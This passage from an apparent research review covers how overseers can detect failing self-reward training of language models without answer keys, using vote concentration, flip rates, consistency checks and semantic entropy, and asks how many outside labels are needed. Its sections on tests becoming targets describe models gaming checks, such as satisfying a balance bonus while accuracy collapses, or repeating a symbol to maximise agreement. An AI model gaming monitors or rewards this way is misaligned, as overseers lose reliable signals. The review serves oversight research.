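Burns and colleagues have evidence for this. They reached 70.1% accuracy without a consistency rule, by taking the direction along which pairs of activations differed most, which is close to the 71.2% of CCS. A handful of unlabelled pairs was often enough to train the probe. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, so it had probably learned something more general than whether a review was positive. Some of Canavan and colleagues' results also fit, since changes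 of tense and punctuation did little harm.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of how Burns and colleagues built the pairs. The statements in each pair are identical except for the last word, and CCS removes the average effect of that word, which leaves few features other than truth for it to find. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave similar answers, which suggests that the pairs matter more than the consistency rule. When the data contained another prominent feature, such as Alice's opinion or a political leaning, the methods usually found that feature instead of truth.

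Testing the reply on ordinary benchmarks has a deeper problem. People wrote the answer keys, and informed people are right on most of the questions. Suppose expert opinion agrees with the truth on 99% of a benchmark's questions. A method that found expert opinion would score 99%, and nobody could tell from the score that it had found expert opinion instead of the truth. Even TruthfulQA helps little, since corrections to the misconceptions in it have been published. On questions beyond human competence, expert opinion is likely to be wrong more often, and a model will have read a great deal of it.

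A better test would use a subject in which the experts were wrong. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid, and their advice about diet and rest was consistent with that view. Researchers in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Someone could train a model only on medical text from before 1980, apply an elicitation method to claims about ulcers, and see whether the resulting labels match what doctors believed at the time.

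## Whether failure can be noticed without an answer key

Researchers noticed these collapses only because they held the answer keys. An overseer without a key would see just the rising self-reward.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) simulates a very simple version of this situation. The simulated model answers many yes-or-no questions, and every answer depends partly on one shared setting. Two runs differed only in the number of training questions, and in both the majority-vote reward climbed toward its maximum. Accuracy stayed near 80% in the run with fewer questions. In the other run, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question, so accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The reward rose faster in this failing run, so an overseer comparing the two would probably have preferred it.

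### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues propose a measure that seems to solve the problem. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which "reward accuracy" drops below 1% while a model trains on majority votes. They designed it to compare models with little compute before ordinary training on gold labels. They tested seven models from three families, using settings chosen to make them collapse quickly, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from gold-label training. The seven test runs used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven on gold labels.

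The paper states that this measure needs no gold labels and works even where verification is unavailable. Its appendix defines reward accuracy, for $M$ questions with $N$ rollouts each, as

$$\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{vote}}(y_{ij})=r_{\text{gold}}(y_{ij})\big].$$

Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts whose majority-vote reward equals the reward an answer key would have given, so calculating it requires the key. Finding the step where training collapses therefore requires gold labels, even though the training itself does not. On the car question, only the rollout that answered 50 gets the same reward from the majority vote and the answer key, so reward accuracy is 1 in 8. Once all eight rollouts answer 45, it is zero.

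Even with an answer key, the 1% threshold detects only a near-total collapse. A model that became certain of all its answers but was right on only 60% of questions would have a reward accuracy of 60%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes a collapse under majority voting in which reward accuracy fell to around 40%. On four-option questions, a model that always chose the same option would be right about a quarter of the time, so its reward accuracy would never fall to 1%.

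Without an answer key, the closest thing an overseer could compute is agreement, the average majority-vote reward. He and colleagues found that agreement approached its maximum both in the runs that collapsed on DAPO and in the stable runs on 32 problems, including the one that started from wrong majorities.

How quickly agreement rises may be more informative. Agreement reached its maximum by step 180 for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, but stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for more stable models of the same size, which had specialised in mathematics or learned from worked reasoning. Near-total agreement on thousands of hard problems is suspicious in a small model that can't solve most of them, but an overseer would not know how much agreement to expect from a stronger model.

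### Signs that need no labels

Several other quantities can be computed from the model alone. Each reveals some failures but can also look the same in a healthy run.

| Sign | Failure it can reveal | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vote concentration | Loss of variety in the answers | Correct answers also end in agreement |
| Entropy of the output | A model becoming nearly deterministic | Entropy falls in successful runs too |
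| Response length | Missing reasoning, or padding with repeated text | Healthy training can shorten answers sharply |
| Share of readable answers | Output with no final answer | Gibberish followed by a final answer counts as readable |
| Drift from the starting model | A sudden change in general behaviour | Sharpening a wrong answer may need little drift |

Answer length is an especially mixed signal of failure. Answers became much shorter in Jin and colleagues' code runs, where accuracy fell, and in Zuo and colleagues' test-time runs on easy problems, where accuracy rose.

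The share of readable answers is useful mainly early in training, when a model is learning to finish its solutions. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that a model can maximise agreement by repeatedly putting a common symbol where the final answer belongs. Every answer would then be readable, even if none were correct.

A model can even drift less by becoming certain of a wrong answer than of the right one. Under Theorem 1, a model that becomes certain of an answer with starting probability $p$ drifts by $\ln(1/p)$ on that question, measured by KL divergence. In the earlier example, a wrong answer began at 40% and the right one at 35%. Becoming certain of the wrong answer takes a drift of 0.92, compared with 1.05 for the right one, so a limit on drift would slightly favour the error.

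Combining signs works better than relying on one, though the evidence comes from a different kind of training. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents rewarded for their predictions. Falling entropy alone gave false alarms in several healthy runs, including one where entropy was at 0.04 just before performance jumped from 28% to 59%. A rule that also required the prediction score to reach 0.95 and length to reach 95% of its limit caught all three collapses held out for testing, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance.

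However, they set the thresholds using four runs they already knew had collapsed, and knowing that required an independent measure of success. An overseer could develop such a rule in a subject with an answer key and apply it to one without, but would have to assume that collapse looks the same in both.

False alarms are a problem too, because they can lead a team to stop a healthy run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends watching for questions on which every rollout earns the same reward. It also describes a 32-billion-parameter model that showed zero reward on 70% of its steps while training on hard competition mathematics with an answer key. The team had already written the order to stop the run when they found that nothing was wrong. The model was failing some questions every time and learning steadily from the others.

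### Answers pooled across questions

A healthy model gives different answers to different questions, so an overseer could pool the final answers from a batch and check how often the most common one appears. This would catch a model that was starting to answer 1 to everything.

Ding's simulation explains why such a collapse tends to happen only with many questions, as in the runs of 128 and 512 problems by He and colleagues. Let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model prefers "yes" on question $i$, and write it as

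$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v .$$

The term $u_i$ belongs to that question alone, while $v$ affects every question, like a general preference for one answer. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strong this shared effect is. Training on $N$ questions gives each $u_i$ about $1/N$ of the updates, but every update changes $v$. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle each one, and a small random bias in $v$ has more time to grow. Once it is large enough, it overturns the answers that lean the other way. Ding derives a critical number of questions,

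$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In the simulations, halving $\lambda$ raised this number somewhat more than fourfold. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also traces the collapse to shared parameters, but calls it inevitable under majority voting. The existence of a critical number, and the stable runs on small training sets, suggest that it isn't.

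The outcome of a simulated run was usually decided within the first 100 of 300 passes through the data, while many questions were still unsettled, so pooling a model's answers across questions might give an early warning. Pooling would not reveal a model that answers 45 to the car question and gives other wrong answers to other questions, because the pooled answers would still vary.

Ding also tried to predict collapse before training. He trained small Transformers (the type of network used in language models) to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum, and measured in advance how strongly an update on one question affected the others. These measurements separated collapsing runs from stable ones fairly well (AUROC 0.87). But predictions of whether a run would collapse were right only 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network collapsed in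 17 of 42 runs even though the theory predicted almost no risk. Nobody has yet tried the measurements on a pretrained language model.

### Watching single questions

TTRL-Guard, the method that Lin and colleagues built to protect correct minority answers, follows each question separately. It uses two quantities that need no labels. The match rate is the share of rollouts that agree with the majority. (The paper's introduction uses the same name for the share of majority answers that are correct, which does need labels.) The flip rate is how often the majority answer changed over the last $W$ votes on question $i$:

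$$\mathrm{FR}_i^t=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,s}\neq\hat y_i^{\,s-1}\big],$$

where $\hat y_i^{\,s}$ is the majority answer at step $s$. In their runs, the flip rate rose while answers were competing and fell once one had won, before accuracy visibly dropped. TTRL-Guard marks a question as high-risk if its flip rate was once high and its match rate is now high, and then skips some of the updates on that question.

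A contested question may settle on the right answer. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, 13 hard problems went from a wrong majority to a right one, so the majority answer on each must have flipped at least once. The detector can't distinguish these from questions on which a correct answer lost. False alarms do little harm, though, because the model has almost nothing left to learn from a question once its rollouts agree. That may be why the method helps without access to the right answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 45.5% with the full method and 42.3% with plain majority voting. For Qwen3-4B, it was 59.7% and 57.6%.

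Misconceptions are harder to catch by watching for changes in a model's majority answer, because the majority never changes if the model has always given the same wrong answer. Lin and colleagues slightly reduce the reward on questions whose answer has never been challenged, because they suspect the model is stuck on a wrong answer. Their formula applies the same reduction to easy questions that the model always gets right.

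Measuring the flip rate also requires repeated votes on the same question. These happen naturally when a model trains for many passes on 30 problems, but not when it sees each of 17,000 problems once. An overseer of a long training run could set aside a few hundred unlabelled questions and have the model vote on them again at regular intervals.

### Consistency as a test

ICM uses consistency to choose labels for training. Using consistency only as a test gives firmer information, because two contradictory answers can't both be right.

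In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checking a model's answers for contradictions when people can't grade them. In their tests, a superhuman chess engine gave opposite evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over the years, although a record can only improve. A model making bail decisions granted bail to a defendant only after a felony was added to the person's criminal record. The researchers found these contradictions without needing to know the correct evaluation, forecast or ruling.

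Contradictions also put a minimum on the error rate. Suppose an overseer asks 100 separate pairs of yes-or-no questions and finds that the two answers contradict each other in 20 pairs. At least 20 of the 200 answers must be wrong, so the error rate is at least 10%. If no answers contradict each other, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Which errors a check catches depends on the rule it tests. In the car question, doubling both speeds should double the average speed. A model that answers 1 to everything fails this check, but a model that takes the midpoint passes, because its answer rises from 45 to 90 km/h. Another rule is that average speed multiplied by total time must equal total distance. If the town is 60 km away, the outward journey takes two hours and the return takes one, so the car covers 120 km in three hours. At an average of 45 km/h it would have covered 135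 km, so this check exposes the midpoint model's mistake if the model gets the times right.

To notice failure without an answer key, an overseer needs a rule that they know is true and that a mistaken model would break. People may still know general rules, such as the laws of probability, when a question is too hard for them to judge any single answer.

Forecasting is a good example, because nobody can grade a forecast until the event happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on either party that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20 and never have to pay out more than $1. Forecasters with fewer contradictions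 tended to be more accurate once the results were known, with lower Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome). Consistency is therefore useful for ranking forecasters, but a consistent forecaster could still be wrong, for example by giving every event with two outcomes a 50% chance.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known test of this kind checks whether a model contradicts itself when it answers the same question several times. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the critics of CCS, developed it with Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Yarin Gal in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in Nature in 2024. The method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. If $p(c)$ is the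 share of answers in group $c$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

High semantic entropy means that the model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

Farquhar and his co-authors claim only that semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, in which the model gives a different wrong answer each time. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because it learned them from its training data. On the car question, the eight rollouts split 5, 2 and 1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90. After majority-vote training has taught the model to answer 45 every time, the entropy is 0 and no longer warns of an error, even though the model's chance of being right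 has fallen from 25% to zero.

Researchers have since turned semantic entropy into a training reward. EMPO (2025) rewards each rollout according to the share of rollouts with the same meaning. On the car question, the reward is 5/8 for 45, 2/8 for 40 and 1/8 for 50. He and colleagues class EMPO with the other rewards that sharpen a model's existing preferences. Semantic entropy remains a reasonable check on a model that hasn't been trained to agree with itself, but after majority-vote or EMPO training, a low value mostly shows that training made the model's answers agree.

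### When a test becomes a target

A warning sign is informative because it appears more often in failing models than in healthy ones, and training can remove that difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's rollouts all agree on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 10% of those it gets wrong. Unanimity is then nine times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. If training makes the rollouts unanimous on every question, the overseer can no longer use unanimity to tell right answers from wrong ones.

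Ding shows this happening with pooled answers. He added a bonus that rewarded the model for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across the batch. In the simulation, the bonus prevented the collapse and accuracy held. In the small Transformer, the answers stayed balanced but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had settled on another rule, unrelated to the task, that produced equal numbers of each answer, so checking for an imbalance would not have revealed the failure.

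A test can lose its value even if it isn't part of the reward, because the reward may still affect its results. For example, a majority-vote reward lowers semantic entropy and the flip rate without measuring either. Checks that link different questions should be less affected, since majority voting scores each question separately, but a reward for consistency across questions would affect them too. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that models and their evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. They recommend measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the model's ability.

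Overseers can also weaken a test by acting on it. Suppose a check misses 10% of failed runs, and an overseer restarts training with new settings whenever the check raises an alarm. If every run is a failure, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will pass, and the overseer would keep that one. Using a check only once, on a finished model, avoids this problem, but if the model fails, the overseer needs a new check for the next attempt.

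## How much outside information is needed

An overseer who can't tell from the model alone whether training has failed needs some outside information. Majority-vote training uses none, and in long runs it often collapses. Training with a gold label for every question usually keeps improving the model. Intermediate options include gold labels for a few questions, a program that checks part of each answer, and gold labels only for questions easier than the ones that matter. If one of these reliably stopped collapse, the overseer of an expert-level task could collect a few hundred judgments instead of many thousands.

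How much work people do is a poor guide to how much outside information a training method receives. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang and colleagues, ranks training methods on five levels by how much continuing work people do. One level covers rewards that need no human evaluation, including both majority votes and proof checkers. People do equally little in both cases, but only the proof checker can reject an answer that every rollout gives.

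### Labels for a tenth or a fifth of the questions

In *DE-Venus*, a different group (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran several training methods in one software framework. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the harder part of a large math dataset, with gold labels for all, a tenth or none of the problems.

| Method | Share of problems with gold labels | Average on mathematics benchmarks | Average on general reasoning benchmarks |
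|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes (best label-free method) | 0% | 42.7% | 67.0% |
| TraPO | 10% | 43.8% | 67.2% |
| GeoMin | 10% | 47.9% | 69.5% |
| Gold labels | 100% | 46.7% | 69.0% |

The two methods that have labels for only some questions use those labels to decide which majority votes to trust. TraPO tracks how the majority answer's share of the rollouts changes during training, and keeps the unlabelled questions where it changes as it does on the labelled ones. GeoMin uses the labelled questions to learn what the model's activations look like in right and wrong rollouts. It then keeps a majority vote if the rollouts that agree with it have activations like those of right rollouts and the others have activations like those of wrong ones.

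GeoMin's 1.2-point lead over full supervision is small enough to call a tie. The difference between the two filters is more informative, since the same labels added about one point with TraPO and five with GeoMin.

A second test, on predicting credit limits for loan applicants, compared filtered and unfiltered votes more directly. Yang and colleagues had 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, and scaled the scores so that training on the labelled cases alone scored 100. Adding the unlabelled cases with unfiltered self-reward, either majority votes or an entropy reward, lowered the score to 97. Adding them with TraPO or GeoMin raised it to 111 and 114 respectively. The size of these gains is hard to judge because the absolute scores were withheld.

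In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues ask which questions are worth labeling. Suppose the majority vote is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and the overseer can label 20. Labeling 20 at random would correct about six errors and leave 24, while labeling only questions where the vote is wrong would leave 10.

Wrong votes also differ in how much harm they do. In the variant of the update rule that Wang and colleagues use, the bracket for each rollout is also divided by the spread of the rewards, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma$. They measure what a label would change by comparing the brackets $A_i$ from the gold label with the brackets $\tilde A_i$ from the vote:

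$$\text{gap}=\sqrt{\sum_i\big(A_i-\tilde A_i\big)^2}.$$

With eight rollouts on the car question, where the right answer is 40, the gap depends on how the answers split.

| Answers | Gap | What a gold label would do |
|---|---|---|
| Five say 45, two say 40, one says 50 | 5.28 | Reverse the update, so that the model moves toward 40 |
| Five say 45, three give other wrong answers | 2.83 | Cancel the push toward 45, but teach nothing |
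| All eight say 45 | 0 | Nothing |

A label is worth most when the right answer is present but outvoted. It is worth nothing when the model is unanimous and wrong.

An overseer can't calculate the gap before getting the label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it from the model's activations, the lengths of the rollouts and how the answers split. One estimates whether the vote is right, and the other estimates the gap for votes that are probably wrong. Their method, CARE, gets labels for the 20% of questions with the largest predicted gaps. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, it also trains on the votes for the 25% of questions where the vote looks most reliable, and it skips the other 55%. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

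| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, with 20% labels bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Votes, with 20% labels on the largest true gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% labels | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Gold labels | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Adding labels for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference, and those runs still collapsed. When Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels without the votes, the model did better than with both, so the votes were undoing what the model learned from the labels. CARE even beat the method that was given the true gaps, probably because that method kept the remaining wrong votes and CARE discarded most of them. On logic puzzles, the best setting for the smallest model used no votes and matched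 full supervision with a fifth of the labels.

Collapse stops when outside information keeps wrong votes out of training, not at a particular number of labels, so the same 20% may or may not be enough. Gold labels don't guarantee stability either. Wang and colleagues found training on the logic puzzles unstable until they penalised drift from the starting model, and they report collapse on Phi-4-mini even in what appear to be runs with full labels. This supports the view that the training setup is part of the problem.

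Their stated aim is also the best checkpoint of each run, and finding it requires an answer key. This matters less once the overseer can buy some labels, because she can hold a few back for testing. If accuracy fell from 40% to 5%, the number of right answers to 30 held-back questions would drop from about 12 to one or two. These labels wouldn't prevent a collapse, but she could use them to tell when to stop, provided that accuracy on the held-back questions falls when it falls on the others.

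How much a few labels helped also varied with difficulty. The next table shows how much of the gain from full gold labels each method recovered. HMMT, a university-run competition for school students, is the hardest of the three benchmarks for these models.

| Benchmark | 4B, votes only | 4B, CARE | 8B, votes only | 8B, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86% | 93% | 79% | 95% |
| AIME 2025 | 26% | 73% | 57% | 115% |
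| HMMT February 2025 | 8% | 47% | 16% | 101% |

Votes were almost enough on the easy benchmark but helped little on the hard ones. Labels for a fifth of the questions closed the whole gap for the larger model, but only half of it for the smaller one on HMMT. The two harder benchmarks have 30 problems each, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that a few labels help most when the model can already solve some of the hard problems.

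These results don't show that an overseer could get such labels for superhuman work. In both studies, the labelled questions come from the same training set as the unlabelled ones and cover the same range of difficulty. GeoMin's estimate of what a right answer looks like and CARE's classifiers both depend on this. If no expert could answer the questions, the overseer could not label even a tenth of them.

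### Checks that replace labels

A program can sometimes check an answer that nobody has labelled. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao et al.) uses a second language model to translate the calculation in each rollout into a short Python program, which an interpreter then runs. If the result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets several votes, typically five, instead of one.

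If the programs confirm both rollouts that answered 40 on the car question, 40 gets ten votes against five for 45, and training moves the model toward the right answer. But if the second model also treats average speed as the midpoint of the two speeds, it writes a program that computes $(30+60)/2$. The interpreter evaluates this correctly as 45, but the language model chose the wrong formula, so the wrong answer gets 25 votes.

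| Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Plain votes | Model checks its own answers with code | Separate coding model checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

The separate coding model solves only 1.7% of AIME problems without help, so it can't have supplied the answers. With two of the three models, self-checking did almost as well, which suggests that most of the benefit came from running code or simply from a second look. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a checker that ran no code reached 18.3%, half of the full gain. The gains amount to about one problem in 30. The checker judged only about 73% of rollouts correctly. Discarding every unconfirmed rollout worked less reliably than giving confirmed ones extra votes, because the checker rejected many right answers.

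Code checks are best at catching calculation slips, which are mostly scattered errors. They don't catch misconceptions that the solver and checker share, so they may help least with the most damaging errors.

A logic solver is a firmer check. Liao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on puzzles about two people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth. For example, if A says "B is a liar" and B says "A and I are different kinds," the only consistent answer is that A lies and B tells the truth. A language model translated each puzzle into logical constraints, and Z3, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold at once, checked them. Training on plain votes lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training on checked votes raised it to 78.5%. The outside information comes from the puzzle's own statements, which fix the answer, but the language model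 still has to translate them correctly.

In the Countdown experiment by He and colleagues, a model grades its own answers to arithmetic puzzles. The experiment is labeled "external", but people supplied only the rules of the game, which were written into the grading prompt. The prompt that worked for the base model told it to reject anything that wasn't an arithmetic expression, check that each number appeared exactly once, calculate the result, and not look for its own solution.

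The grades were poor, and their accuracy settled only somewhere above one half. Learning can continue with grades that bad if the mistakes are random. By Wilson and colleagues' formula, if 40% of the grades were wrong at random, the update would still point in the right direction but be a fifth of its normal size. According to He and colleagues, external checks stay equally reliable as a model becomes more sophisticated. This is true of a program that evaluates the expression, which would take a few lines of code and always be right, but not of a grader whose weights change with every update.

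### Labels on easier questions only

When a task is beyond human competence, the available labels will most likely be for easier questions in the same subject. The hope is that a model trained to answer those questions correctly will also be right on the harder ones, which people can't check.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles with three to seven people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. With gold labels for every training puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B-Base went from 0% to 8.1% accuracy on eight-person puzzles, about the same as its 6.8% on seven-person puzzles. With majority votes instead of gold labels, it reached only 1.3% on eight-person puzzles. The gold-label training therefore carried over to puzzles with one more person without a visible drop in accuracy. But accuracy had already fallen from 40.3% on three-person puzzles, and adding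 one person is a much smaller step than going from solved to unsolved mathematics.

Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one benchmark and tested it on another. They used votes instead of labels, but votes on easy problems are usually right, so the experiment resembles training on easy labels.

| Training | AIME 2024, plain votes | AIME 2024, votes checked with code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.7% |
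| On MATH-500 (easier) | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| On AIME 2024 itself | 15.8% | 20.8% |

Training on the easier problems gave about 40% of the gain from training on the hard ones with plain votes, and about half with checked votes. The comparison favours the hard problems, because the model trained on AIME had practised the test questions. Some of the gain that carried over may also have had little to do with mathematics. In one case, eight science problems raised a model's mathematics score as much as eight mathematics problems did. Canavan and colleagues' probes, which learned about truth from comparing numbers, also gave mixed results.

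Easy labels therefore help, but the evidence covers only short steps between similar tasks. The longer the step, the more the overseer relies on the model having learned to give the true answer, rather than a different rule that gives the same answers on easy questions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. This is a large example of a model producing results faster than people can check them. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Whether or not self-reward played any part in the model's training, the case shows how far outside checks reach in mathematics, the subject where they are most available.

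Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Two months earlier, all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had a Lean proof.

Errors emerged within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean would normally reject such a step, so it had presumably not checked the faulty arguments.

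Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The share that needs withdrawal or revision is at least that high, since few people had read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority.

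For some of these, the human check may fail altogether. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict alone can't settle whether the manuscript is wrong or a strong model rejected a correct proof.

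The formalised results are the best evidence that a small amount of human input can achieve a lot. A person needs to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the claim in the manuscript, because a model could prove an easier theorem than the one it claims to prove. Lean checks the proof, which may take a hundred pages when the statement takes one. Formalising need not take long either. OpenAI reported spending 88 hours developing its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 more formalising and verifying it, according to Mint.

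But Lean can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, so even mathematics has no checker for research judgment. Mathematicians disagreed about the value of the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era, while the Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

### Questions with no checker and no early outcome

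Outside information is scarcest for research judgment and long-range forecasting. The outcome of a thirty-year forecast arrives too late to train on, and the usual measures of good research, such as peer review and citations, are opinions. An overseer could train on forecasts that resolve within months, or on past questions using a model that has read only older text. Both methods provide labels on easier questions, so the same doubt about long steps applies.

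The argument that a few labels would still suffice starts from the elicitation view, which assumes that the model already represents the truth along with several rivals, such as popular belief or political leaning. The labels then only have to show which one the overseer wants. If a rival agrees with the truth on a share $q$ of questions, the chance that it agrees on all $n$ randomly chosen labeled questions is $q^n$. The table gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one disagreement.

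| Share of labelled questions on which the rival matches the truth | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 100% | No number is enough |

Little outside information is needed. About 300 labels are enough to expose even a rival that is right 99% of the time. Training must then act on the few disagreements instead of treating them as noise, which is difficult.

The last row covers labels written by experts. These match expert opinion on every question, including the ones the experts get wrong, so no number of them can teach a model to prefer the truth to expert opinion. Easy questions don't help, because experts are right about nearly all of them. Buying labels selectively doesn't help much either. When a model has absorbed the experts' misconception about a question and repeats it in every rollout, CARE's gap is zero, and methods that buy labels for the questions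 with the most varied answers treat that question as already mastered.

Methods that repair wrong labels face the same obstacle. Yang and colleagues tested one that replaces a label when the model increasingly and consistently prefers another answer. It improved accuracy at every error rate they tried, but it recovered little when 90% of the labels were wrong and matched mistakes the model makes. A misconception shared by the labeller and the model is even harder to correct, because the two never disagree and so the method never replaces the label.

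Labels could separate truth from expert opinion only if experts did not write them and would have got them wrong, as with a surprising experimental result or the outcome of a forecast that most specialists missed. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts may qualify. Infobae reports that, according to several mathematicians, some of the questions the model answered were very specific or ran contrary to what experts believed. A Lean proof of a theorem that specialists expected to be false provides a gold label that contradicts expert opinion. A few dozen such labels might teach a model more about the difference between truth and expert opinion than thousands of textbook answers, at least within mathematics. An overseer could test whether the model also learned this difference in medicine by using a case where experts were wrong, such as the cause of stomach ulcers.
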